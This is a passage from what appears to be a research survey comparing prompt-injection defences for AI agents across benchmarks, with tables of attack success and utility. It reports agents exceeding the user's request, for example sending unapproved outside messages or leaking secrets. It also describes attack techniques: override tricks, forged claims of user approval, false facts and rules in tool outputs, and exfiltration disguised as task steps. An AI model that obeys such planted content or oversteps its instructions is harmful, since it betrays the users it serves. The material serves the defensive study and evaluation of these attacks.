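In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran eight published defences on the same sets of tasks, each in its default settings. Four of these try to let the agent finish its work. PISanitizer prompts a model to follow any instruction in the outside text, then deletes the words that draw the most attention inside the model. DataFilter and PromptArmor use language models to remove injections, and SecAlign++ is a model trained with the revised SecAlign recipe. The other four are detectors, which block the whole text if they flag it. PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, DataSentinel is a language model trained to detect injections, and Attention Tracker looks for unusual patterns in a model's attention.

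The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of attacked cases, with the relative reduction R in brackets.

| Defence | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP, single pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 3% (0.90) | 7% (0.83) | 7% (0.83) | 38% (−0.03) |
| DataFilter | 0% (1.00) | 8% (0.81) | 3% (0.93) | 27% (0.27) |
| PromptArmor | 5% (0.83) | 6% (0.86) | 1% (0.98) | 37% (0.00) |
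| SecAlign++ | 1% (0.97) | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| DataSentinel | 2% (0.93) | 32% (0.24) | 39% (0.03) | 25% (0.32) |
| PromptGuard | 0% (1.00) | 22% (0.48) | 28% (0.30) | 2% (0.95) |
| PIGuard | 0% (1.00) | 15% (0.64) | 4% (0.90) | 0% (1.00) |
| Attention Tracker | 1% (0.97) | 6% (0.86) | 1% (0.98) | 0% (1.00) |

A team that tested only on InjecAgent would approve all eight defences. On WASP, PISanitizer and PromptArmor had no effect; PISanitizer's extra percentage point is one case in 84. DataSentinel stopped nearly every attack on InjecAgent but almost none on AgentDyn.

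The columns differ in model and attack wording as well as in tasks. The InjecAgent runs used Llama-3.1-8B and that benchmark's "enhanced" attack wording, while the AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs used GPT-4o and a different wording. DataSentinel's collapse therefore spans two models and two attack wordings. Geng and colleagues also reduced WASP to a static test. They gave the model one web page per case, with no browser and no further steps, and a language model judged whether the answer started to follow the injection. PISanitizer may have failed there because of the web text, the model or the attack wording, and the table can't show which.

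Comparing AgentDojo with AgentDyn is fairer, because the model and the attack wording were the same in both. From AgentDojo to AgentDyn, R fell from 0.24 to 0.03 for DataSentinel and from 0.48 to 0.30 for PromptGuard, but rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for PIGuard. So the tasks do affect R, but the direction depends on the defence.

SecAlign++ has no R outside InjecAgent because it is itself a modified model and can't run on GPT-4o. This also makes its utility hard to compare with the undefended baseline. On AgentDojo, agents completed 52% of user tasks with no defence and 19% with SecAlign++, but the 52% is GPT-4o's score. On AgentDyn, SecAlign++ completed 7% of tasks with an ASR of 4%. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured similar figures for the small 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's defended model, which completed 7.2% under attack with an ASR of 5.3%. The 70-billion version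 completed 53.4%, so much of the apparent loss probably comes from using a small model.

DataFilter and PromptArmor more clearly reduce how many tasks an agent can complete. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed 56% of tasks with no defence, 25% with DataFilter and 6% with PromptArmor. On the WASP pages, DataFilter reduced the share of achievable tasks from 62% to 6%.

The agent table omits utility for the four detectors, which makes them look better than they are, especially Attention Tracker. Attention Tracker stops attacks by rejecting nearly everything. In a separate test on documents that contained no attack, it cut average utility from 74% to 15%, and to zero on five of 13 document collections.

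### Keeping the model fixed

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they ran GPT-4o on all four of their benchmarks. Their own defence, the Sanitizer, is a language model that reads the user's request and each tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. The fourth benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to it. The values of R are:

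| Defence | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | InjecAgent | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ASR | 57.7% | 68.8% | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Repeating the user's request | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Detector | 0.86 | not reported | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Sanitizer | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Repeating the user's request stopped most attacks on InjecAgent but hardly any on τ-bench, even though the model was the same. The detector had a perfect score on τ-bench, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 51.7% to 6.9%. On AgentDojo, the same detector cut utility from 83.0% to 41.5%. The Sanitizer, which used the same prompt for every benchmark, reduced utility much less, by nine points on AgentDojo and not at all on τ-bench.

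Even here the attacks differ between benchmarks. An experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, comes closer to varying only the task. They added one paragraph to the agent's prompt, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Claude Opus 4.6 then attacked the same three models in six scenarios, with and without the paragraph. It wrote new attacks for each run, so the wording still varied. Overall, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 without the paragraph to 70 of 270 with it (R = 0.36).

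Few of the scenarios had results close to that average. In one, the agent decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes a rebuttal that claims false authority. With the defence, successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none (R = 1). In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to extract it. With the same models and the same defence, successful attacks stayed at 18 of 45 (R = 0). The defence paragraph instructs the model how to handle a suspicious addendum, but a request for a password contains no addendum.

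### Longer documents and plainer attacks

Geng and colleagues also tested the eight defences without an agent, on 1,700 questions, summaries and coding exercises from 13 collections. The attacker tried to make the model include a phishing link or an advertisement in its answer, or falsely claim that the user's quota had run out or that a server had failed. The "plain" attack gave only the instruction, while the "combined" attack added familiar tricks, such as telling the model to ignore what came before. Most of the defences protected a small model, Qwen3-4B.

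| Defence | Utility, no attack | ASR, combined attack | ASR, plain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 37% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 4% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 30% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives DataFilter an ASR of 52% and 51%, but in its table these are utility figures.)

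The combined attack's tricks helped the attacker when there was no defence, but the plain instruction got through more often against five of the eight defences. DataFilter's R fell from 0.69 against the combined attack to 0.34 against the plain one, and DataSentinel's fell from 0.83 to 0.54. These defences seem to have learned to recognise the tricks better than the injection itself. Both attacks are static, and an adaptive attack designed by Geng and colleagues got past most of the defences far more often.

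The length of the document mattered at least as much. On short passages from SQuAD, a question-answering set, PromptGuard cut the combined attack's ASR from 97% to 0%. On government reports more than twenty times as long, ASR fell only from 89% to 83%. With PIGuard, ASR was 0% on the short passages and 72% on the reports. PromptGuard can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the injection probably fell outside the part it processed, though Geng and colleagues did not test this. DataSentinel instead flagged harmless long documents. When the task was to find the right passage in a long text, utility without any attack was 8% with DataSentinel, against 100% with no defence. An assistant that moves from short emails to long attachments could run into either problem.

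Changing the attacker's goal can also greatly change how often attacks succeed against an undefended model. On the SQuAD passages, the plain attack worked on GPT-5 in 70% of cases and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%. Chen and colleagues had measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.2% for GPT-5 on AgentDojo. GPT-5 showed a similar gap between AgentDojo and SEP, the benchmark of stray instructions in documents. A model that resists nearly every attack on an agent benchmark may therefore still need a defence when it summarises documents.

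### Shortcuts learned in training

A defence trained on examples of attacks can learn features that happen to be common in those examples, in place of whatever makes them attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, define three such shortcuts:

- Position bias: the defence is more likely to reject a harmless piece of text because it comes later in the prompt.
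- Token trigger bias: it is more likely to reject harmless text that contains a word common in attacks, whatever the word means there.
- Topic generalisation bias: the defended model does much worse on harmless tasks from subjects that its defensive training did not cover.

They looked for these in five detectors and in two trained defences, the original SecAlign and its predecessor StruQ, each applied to Llama 3 and Mistral. All the inputs were harmless, so the study measures false refusals and lost accuracy, not missed attacks.

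To test for position bias, they put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and asked the model to answer both. A missing answer counted as a refusal. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the results were:

| Defended model | Refused, first question | Refused, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
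| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama figures are weaker evidence against these defences than they appear, because the Llama prompt placed the second question in the slot that the defences reserve for untrusted data. A model that ignored that question was behaving as trained. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same user message, so its results are better evidence of a positional shortcut. In a further test with five questions, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's answers dropped off sharply from the second question.

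This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the original SecAlign's training injections all came at the end of the data. Li, Yu and colleagues did not test Chen and colleagues' revised recipe, which may have less of this bias.

The test for token triggers used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, and Lakera's flagged 58.5% compared with 9.1%. But the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, so a better test is to remove the trigger words from the same 113 prompts. This lowered ProtectAI's rate by 30 percentage points, Lakera's by only 11, and PromptGuard 2's from 11.5% to 1.7%. Deepset's detector still flagged 86.7% of the prompts without the trigger words, so those words can't be its main problem. Some detectors do rely on trigger words, but this explains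 fewer of their false alarms than the first comparison suggests.

The evidence for topic bias is weaker still. Li, Yu and colleagues report that average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell by up to 18.8 points after defensive training. Three of their four averages for defended models match those from the two-question test to within rounding, so the loss may again be mostly position bias. Counting only the first question in each pair avoids this bias, and by that measure accuracy on MMLU fell by 8 to 16 points.

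*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows more directly how shortcuts weaken detection on new data. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. He measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points.

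Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can score well just by recognising the dataset. To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing from the training, w_j^(−i):

r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ]

A feature with r_j close to 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out, while one with r_j close to zero or negative was useful only because of one particular dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of the second kind, and the usual statistical remedies did not close the gap.

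A team can use the leave-one-out method without the rest of this setup. If it trains a detector on emails from several departments, it can leave one department out of training and test on that one. The team also needs to check how the detector handles different text formats. Agents constantly read text in the data format that tools return, and in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), structural changes such as wrapping a prompt in that format mainly caused detectors to flag harmless text.

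### Tasks that require the agent to follow outside instructions

Some defences can take a simpler shortcut and ignore every instruction that doesn't come from the user. This barely reduces an agent's performance on AgentDojo. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing what the tools return, and that the environment contains few helpful instructions.

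They built AgentDyn to remove this advantage. It has 60 user tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life (managing email or paying bills, for example), and 560 attacked cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish. For example, a user asks for a payment of more than $500, and the bank replies that the account needs verifying and that it has emailed a one-time password. The agent has to find the password in the inbox and enter it, although the user never mentioned this. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

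With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Defence | Benign utility | ASR | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% | 0.18 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 0.27 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% | 0.28 |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 0.96 |
| ProtectAI detector | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.89 |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 0.98 |
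| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.96 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

No defence in the table has both a high R and a utility near the undefended 53.3%. The defences that preserved utility stopped less than a third of the attacks, and the agent could finish few or no tasks under those that stopped nearly all attacks.

PIGuard and the ProtectAI detector could not distinguish the bank's message from an attack. With PIGuard, the agent completes only one task in ten and so has few chances to go wrong, which may partly explain PIGuard's good result on AgentDyn in Geng and colleagues' table. Tool Filter, which picks the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest, removed tools that were only needed later. DRIFT also plans in advance but can revise its plan, and it kept more than half of the undefended agent's utility.

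CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the 12 models. It fixes its plan in advance, so its program for the payment has no line that opens the inbox. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's developers had reported a utility of 53.6% and an attack success rate of 0% with GPT-4o. The attack success rate was also 0% on these 60 tasks.

Progent is supposed to avoid this problem by updating its policy as the agent learns more, and Li, Wen and colleagues describe its results on AgentDojo as strong in both security and utility. On AgentDyn it completed 4 of the 60 tasks with GPT-4o. The model that writes the policy had trouble choosing permissions from so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost everything useful. Better models helped, but utility with Kimi K2.5 was still only 28.3%, compared with 71.7% for the same model undefended. Progent can depend on a user to approve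 wider permissions, and the experimenters had told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so it might do better with an attentive user.

Progent's security also depended on which model wrote its policies. R was 0.96 with GPT-4o, but 0.40 with Qwen3-235B and 0.23 with Qwen3-Coder.

How much of this a company would notice depends on its own mix of work. Suppose a share d of its tasks requires the agent to follow outside instructions. Then the utility it can expect is roughly

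U = (1 − d) U₀ + d U₁

where U₀ is the defence's utility on tasks that the agent can plan in advance and U₁ its utility on the others. For CaMeL, AgentDyn suggests that U₁ is about zero. If it also fails AgentDojo's six tasks of this kind, its 53.6% there implies that U₀ is about 57%. A company where a third of the tasks are of this kind could then expect about 38%. This is a crude estimate, because AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, and length alone reduces success. But it shows why neither benchmark's figure can stand for a real workload. AgentDojo has almost no such tasks, and AgentDyn has nothing else.

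Meta's trained defence had the best practical results. The 70-billion-parameter version completed 55.0% of the tasks with an ASR of 9.0%, while the undefended Llama model completed 10.0% with an ASR of 11.9%. R is only 0.25, far below the 0.87 that Chen and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. But R probably understates the defence's effect here, because the undefended model was too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

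AgentDyn alone gives little reason to add any of these defences to the newest models in the study. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks on it succeeded. Adding Progent would cut utility to 16.7% and lower the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that recent models have seen the standard attack wording in training, and they describe their own attacks as relatively weak against these models. Their utility results are therefore more informative than their security results.

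### What a near-perfect score says about the benchmark

Bhagwatkar and colleagues draw a conclusion from the Sanitizer's success that is unusual in a paper proposing a defence. If one simple prompt can all but solve four public benchmarks, they argue, the benchmarks must be too easy. (They call the security perfect on all four, although 16.3% of attacks still worked on Agent Security Bench.)

Near-perfect scores alone don't prove that a benchmark is too easy, because a very good defence would also get them. One way to tell the difference is to keep the same tasks and strengthen the attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this with AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They tried the benchmark's own attack first and, where it failed, seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information. Where those also failed, a language model revised the attack using feedback from the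 defence.

| Defence | Benchmark's attack | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor's result strongly supports their argument that the earlier attacks were too weak. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, but a handful of fixed templates broke it on most of the Slack cases. The Sanitizer lost its perfect record under the stronger attacks too, but it is still a fairly good defence, since it stopped 70% of cases even though the attacker had many attempts at each.

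Not every defence does well on these benchmarks. Spotlighting left an attack success rate of 41.7% on AgentDojo and 52.6% on τ-bench. A bad score is still a good reason to reject a defence, but the benchmarks can't distinguish between the defences that do well.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found flaws in the benchmarks. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the user's task needs, such as the amounts on a bill. No agent could then finish the task, but a defence could be blamed for the failure. Some checks also fail an agent for sending an extra message along with the correct one. Fixing such problems raised undefended GPT-4o's task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

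Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. They conclude that most of the original successes came from the benchmark and not from a vulnerable agent, but results from their own defence suggest otherwise. The Sanitizer changes only the text of tool results, and it cut the ASR from 68.8% to 16.3% with the forced tools still in place, so most of the successful attacks must have depended on the injected text. The forced tools exaggerated a real vulnerability by giving the agent something harmful to use once the text had persuaded it.

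The Sanitizer may be weaker on tasks where the agent needs to follow an instruction in the text it reads, such as the bank's one-time password task, because it might remove that instruction as suspicious. None of the four benchmarks has many such tasks. PromptArmor and DataFilter, which also clean the text before the agent reads it, lost most of their utility on AgentDyn. The Sanitizer might do better because it is given the user's request, but neither Geng and colleagues nor Li, Wen and colleagues included it in their tests.

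Developers can also unintentionally fit a defence to a public benchmark by adjusting the defence until its scores improve. The AgentBeats security competition, which Jain and colleagues organised in 2026, guarded against this by keeping its final scenarios secret. Teams built attackers and defenders around ten public scenarios, all using the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. The organisers then tested these attackers and defenders on 21 new scenarios. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 valid contests, about 20%, and the attack success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the strongest and weakest defenders.

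Lambda, the organisers' company, reports in *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* that two teams moved 13 places or more between the public and the secret scenarios. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the scenario and then used a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had used general methods throughout. This is evidence that attackers overfitted, and defenders could easily do the same. The competition can't fully rule this out, because the organisers tested whether defenders still helped with ordinary requests only on the ten public scenarios. The median team passed 96.6% of those checks at the first attempt, but a defender tuned to the public scenarios could pass them and still refuse ordinary requests in the other 21.

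## Testing against injected content that does not look like a command

Nearly all the attacks in these benchmarks tell the agent to do something the user never asked for. An attacker can also leave the task unchanged and corrupt the result. Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to settle disputes. Its order record shows that a buyer is owed a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence that puts the figure at $1,074.99. The agent was going to issue a refund anyway, so the attack works if the agent accepts the buyer's figure.

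Researchers disagree about whether this is a prompt injection at all, and the answer affects which attacks a test should include.

### What counts as an injection

The usual definition of indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) object that the same words can be a legitimate request or an attack, as in Hines and colleagues' fifty-dollar example. One of Siu and He's team went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP and, for each, found a routine situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. The team instead defines indirect injection by its source, as an agent acting on a command from someone with no authority to give one.

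In November 2026, Amazon researchers extended this idea from commands to claims. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, planted content is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The attacker controls something the agent encounters during the user's task, and writes it using only invented details or information available to someone in the attacker's role.
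2. The user's request settles the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the planted content would cause a harmful outcome that the testers specified in advance.

In the refund case, the user tells the agent to take the amount from the order record. The buyer has no authority to set the amount, so the buyer's false figure is an injection. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

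The second condition is the hardest to apply. Two annotators independently reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed on the second condition in 84.7% of them, compared with 92.8% for the first and 98.2% for the third. So people sometimes disagree about who has authority even when the designers have tried to make it explicit. The researchers revised or discarded the disputed cases and kept 90.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a stricter definition for data leaks. It compares an agent with an imaginary version of itself that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the imaginary version would not also reveal. Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected order to send the calendar is harmless, since the attacker could have obtained it by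 requesting a meeting, but obeying an order to add a password reset code would be a leak. This definition needs no list of permitted disclosures. But it doesn't cover actions that leak nothing, such as an inflated refund, and an agent that refuses every call would pass.

### Whether an agent could ever tell the difference

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that any defence can fully solve prompt injection. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real. If it trusts such claims, attackers will invent them, but if it ignores them, it will block refunds that really were approved.

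Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is harmful. Because the agent sees the same thing both times, it must act with the same probability p in both:

P(carries out the attack) + P(blocks the legitimate action) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more, whatever the defence.

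The proof is sound, but it applies only if such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that one exists in every deployment, so their paper's title claims more than their theorem proves. A trusted check can tell the two situations apart. In the refund case, the order record would show $1,074.99 if the platform had authorised that amount. Amazon's researchers accept that an agent often can't verify who has authority, which is why every case in their benchmark names the deciding source. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible.

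To test current defences against such claims, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. As PromptGuard's documentation would suggest, two versions of it could not tell the emails apart, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing.

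Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B were also tested on the emails. The user had asked only for a summary, so the correct behaviour was never to reply. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and SecAlign to 88.2%. But they also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the neutral emails, so the false claim raised the reply rate by only a few percentage points. The main failure was that both models did more than the user had asked, and the defensive training seems to have made this worse.

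Stronger false claims can make much more difference. A language model repeatedly rewrote the emails using feedback from the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its main tactic was to forge evidence that the user had agreed. This attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best of the rewritten emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Some of these forgeries should be easy to catch outside the model, since an email program can check whether its user sent a message.

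### One false refund, argued six ways

Amazon's researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the reason given for it, to find out which claims get past which defences. The table shows the six types of reason in the refund case. The attack success rates (ASR) are for undefended agents, first on all cases of each type and then on the 37 cases that had attacks of all six types.

| Type | What the buyer's evidence contains | ASR, all cases | ASR, 37 shared cases |
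|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A demand for $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| Rule | A supposed policy of adding a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Consequence | A warning that a smaller refund will lead to a payment dispute | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Limit | A claim that the system can't process less | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Reading | A claim that the displayed $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 12.5% |
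| Fact | A statement that the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 21.8% |

The benchmark has 1,343 single-type attacks and 90 that combine several types. The attackers are ordinary participants in a simulated office, software project or marketplace, such as vendors, contributors or buyers. They plant their text before the run and don't know the user's exact request.

False rules succeeded more often than orders, by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4). False facts also succeeded more often than orders across all cases, by 3.6 points, but this difference could be chance because each type covers a somewhat different set of cases. On the 37 shared cases, false facts succeeded more than twice as often as orders.

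The next table gives averages over five models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5). The overall ASR includes the combined attacks.

| Defence | Overall ASR | R | Orders | Readings | Facts | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 15.6% | 0.08 | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 0.39 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
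| DRIFT, removal only | 6.6% | 0.61 | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, removal and plan checks | 7.0% | 0.59 | 2.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 0.42 | 8.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 0.09 | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 0.92 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

(ARGUS is unrelated to Argus, the kernel-level defence of Kashyap and colleagues.)

### Where each defence acts

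DRIFT's removal step uses a language model to delete instructions from tool results if they conflict with the user's request. It has an R of 0.84 against orders but only 0.35 against false facts and 0.23 against false readings. In traces with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely deleted 78% to 85% of the orders but only 26% to 34% of the readings and facts. The ones it missed worked about as often as they would have without a defence. A test that used only orders would have made this defence look nearly complete.

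The wording of the attacks doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers rewrote the attacks to get past a similar detector, which saw the planted text and the document around it but not the user's request. The detector flagged 98.9% of orders and 66.3% of false facts before the rewriting, and 74.3% and 31.9% afterwards.

Spotlighting marks everything the tools return, including the buyer's evidence and the order record, so the agent can't use the marking to decide which to believe. Repeating the user's request works better, perhaps because the request names the source the agent should rely on. The researchers also tried a system prompt that ranks sources by trustworthiness. The ASR was 12.8% with a general version and 8.9% with one written for each environment, which caused almost no loss of utility. They warn that the results may be too favourable because these prompts state the same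 principles they used to build the test cases.

Progent acts later, when the agent calls a tool. The task requires a refund, so the policy has to allow one, and the correct amount isn't known until the agent reads the records. In the traced runs, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 tampered calls the agents attempted. It reduced the overall ASR by 1.6 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 4.0 points to an increase of 0.6). It did better in the office environment, where the ASR fell from 14.8% to 6.4%, but benign utility also fell from 92.1% to 43.6%. In the other two environments, the ASR rose slightly.

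ARGUS allows an action that changes something only if the user's request or normal-looking content supports it, so a false statement that looks normal can be enough to allow the action.

More usefully, CaMeL checks where the amount came from. In these tests, values such as amounts and recipients had to come from fields that the researchers had labelled as trusted. That rule should stop a false amount however the buyer argues for it, and CaMeL's ASR was about the same for all six types. But the agent completed only 13.3% of its ordinary tasks under CaMeL, so it had few opportunities to issue a wrong refund. CaMeL cut utility to about a seventh of the undefended level and the ASR to about a thirteenth, so its checks probably gave some protection beyond making the agent less capable. The benchmark can't show how much of that protection would remain in a version of CaMeL that could complete the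 ordinary tasks.

A check on sources can also fail if the attacker's text reaches the agent under a trusted name. *APEX* (2026) points out that existing checks don't specify which part of a source's response supplies a value. For example, an order record might include a comment written by the buyer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a model mistake an attacker's text for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. These attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against existing agent defences, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions. A model that reads fields as text may make this mistake, which a program can avoid by tracking the real fields.

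All 90 of Amazon's cases tell the agent which source has authority, which real users rarely do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much this can matter in scenarios with no attacker. A colleague's email asked the agent to do something it had permission to do and also to message an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. Agents that have to infer who has authority may therefore do worse than those in Amazon's benchmark.

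### Leaks presented as part of the task

An attacker can also write an instruction that looks like a normal step in the user's task. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested this with an agent that summarised a web page while holding a fake secret. The agent had instructions to send the secret only to one trusted address. Each trial compared a clean page with a hostile one, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when given the clean page and leaked it when given the hostile one.

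GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 trials covering ten types of open request. Rahman and Kim then disguised the request, either by presenting it as a technical requirement of the task or by making the attacker's address look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of these 160 trials (40%). One of the eight versions was an undisguised control that never worked, and without it the rate was 46%. Two of the disguised versions worked every time. Five of the six models tested showed this gap between open and disguised requests. The exception was Mistral 7B, which leaked the secret in 26.0% of trials with open requests and 27.5% with disguised ones.

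To test whether the disguise works by getting around the model's duty to keep the secret, Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality rule from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o still ignored every open request, and the ASR for disguised ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, so the rule had made little difference. GPT-4o seems to have ignored the open requests because they were unrelated to its task, and followed the disguised ones because they appeared to be part of it.

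Small changes in wording had a large effect. Five paraphrases of one successful page had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have a 96% chance of at least one success. But when Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages around other technical pretexts, all 130 trials failed. They had expected some of these pages to work and could not explain the pattern. The average over a few wordings is therefore a poor guide to how the next one will perform, and a tester who tries only one could find an attack that always works or one that never does.

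They then tested defences against the disguised requests, using GPT-4o for the first two rows of the table and Llama-3.1-8B for the rest.

| Defence | ASR without | ASR with | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against sending the secret in any form | 31.9% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rule that only lists forbidden ways of sending it | 31.9% | 48.8% | −0.53 |
| Separate input slot for the web page | 21.2% | 38.8% | −0.83 |
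| SecAlign | 21.2% | 32.5% | −0.53 |
| Separate planner and reader | 21.2% | 0% | 1.00 |
| List of permitted destinations | 21.2% | 0% | 1.00 |

Two runs of an identical GPT-4o setup gave 31.9% and 40.0%, so differences of several points can arise by chance, and the negative values don't prove that these defences made matters worse. But neither SecAlign nor the separate slot showed any sign of helping. SecAlign was working as intended in this setup, since it stopped all 20 attempts at a standard injection that the undefended model always followed, but it had not learned to resist instructions that looked like part of the task.

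The last two defences held because neither depends on recognising the attack. The list blocks anything sent to an unknown address. The planner, which is based on CaMeL's central idea, never receives the page, and the reader never has access to the secret. Utility with this split was 90% (nine of ten clean pages), far better than CaMeL's in Amazon's benchmark, but summarising a page is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on the page's content. The list of permitted destinations also blocks legitimate messages to new people, and it would not have stopped the false refund, which goes to the correct buyer but for the wrong amount.

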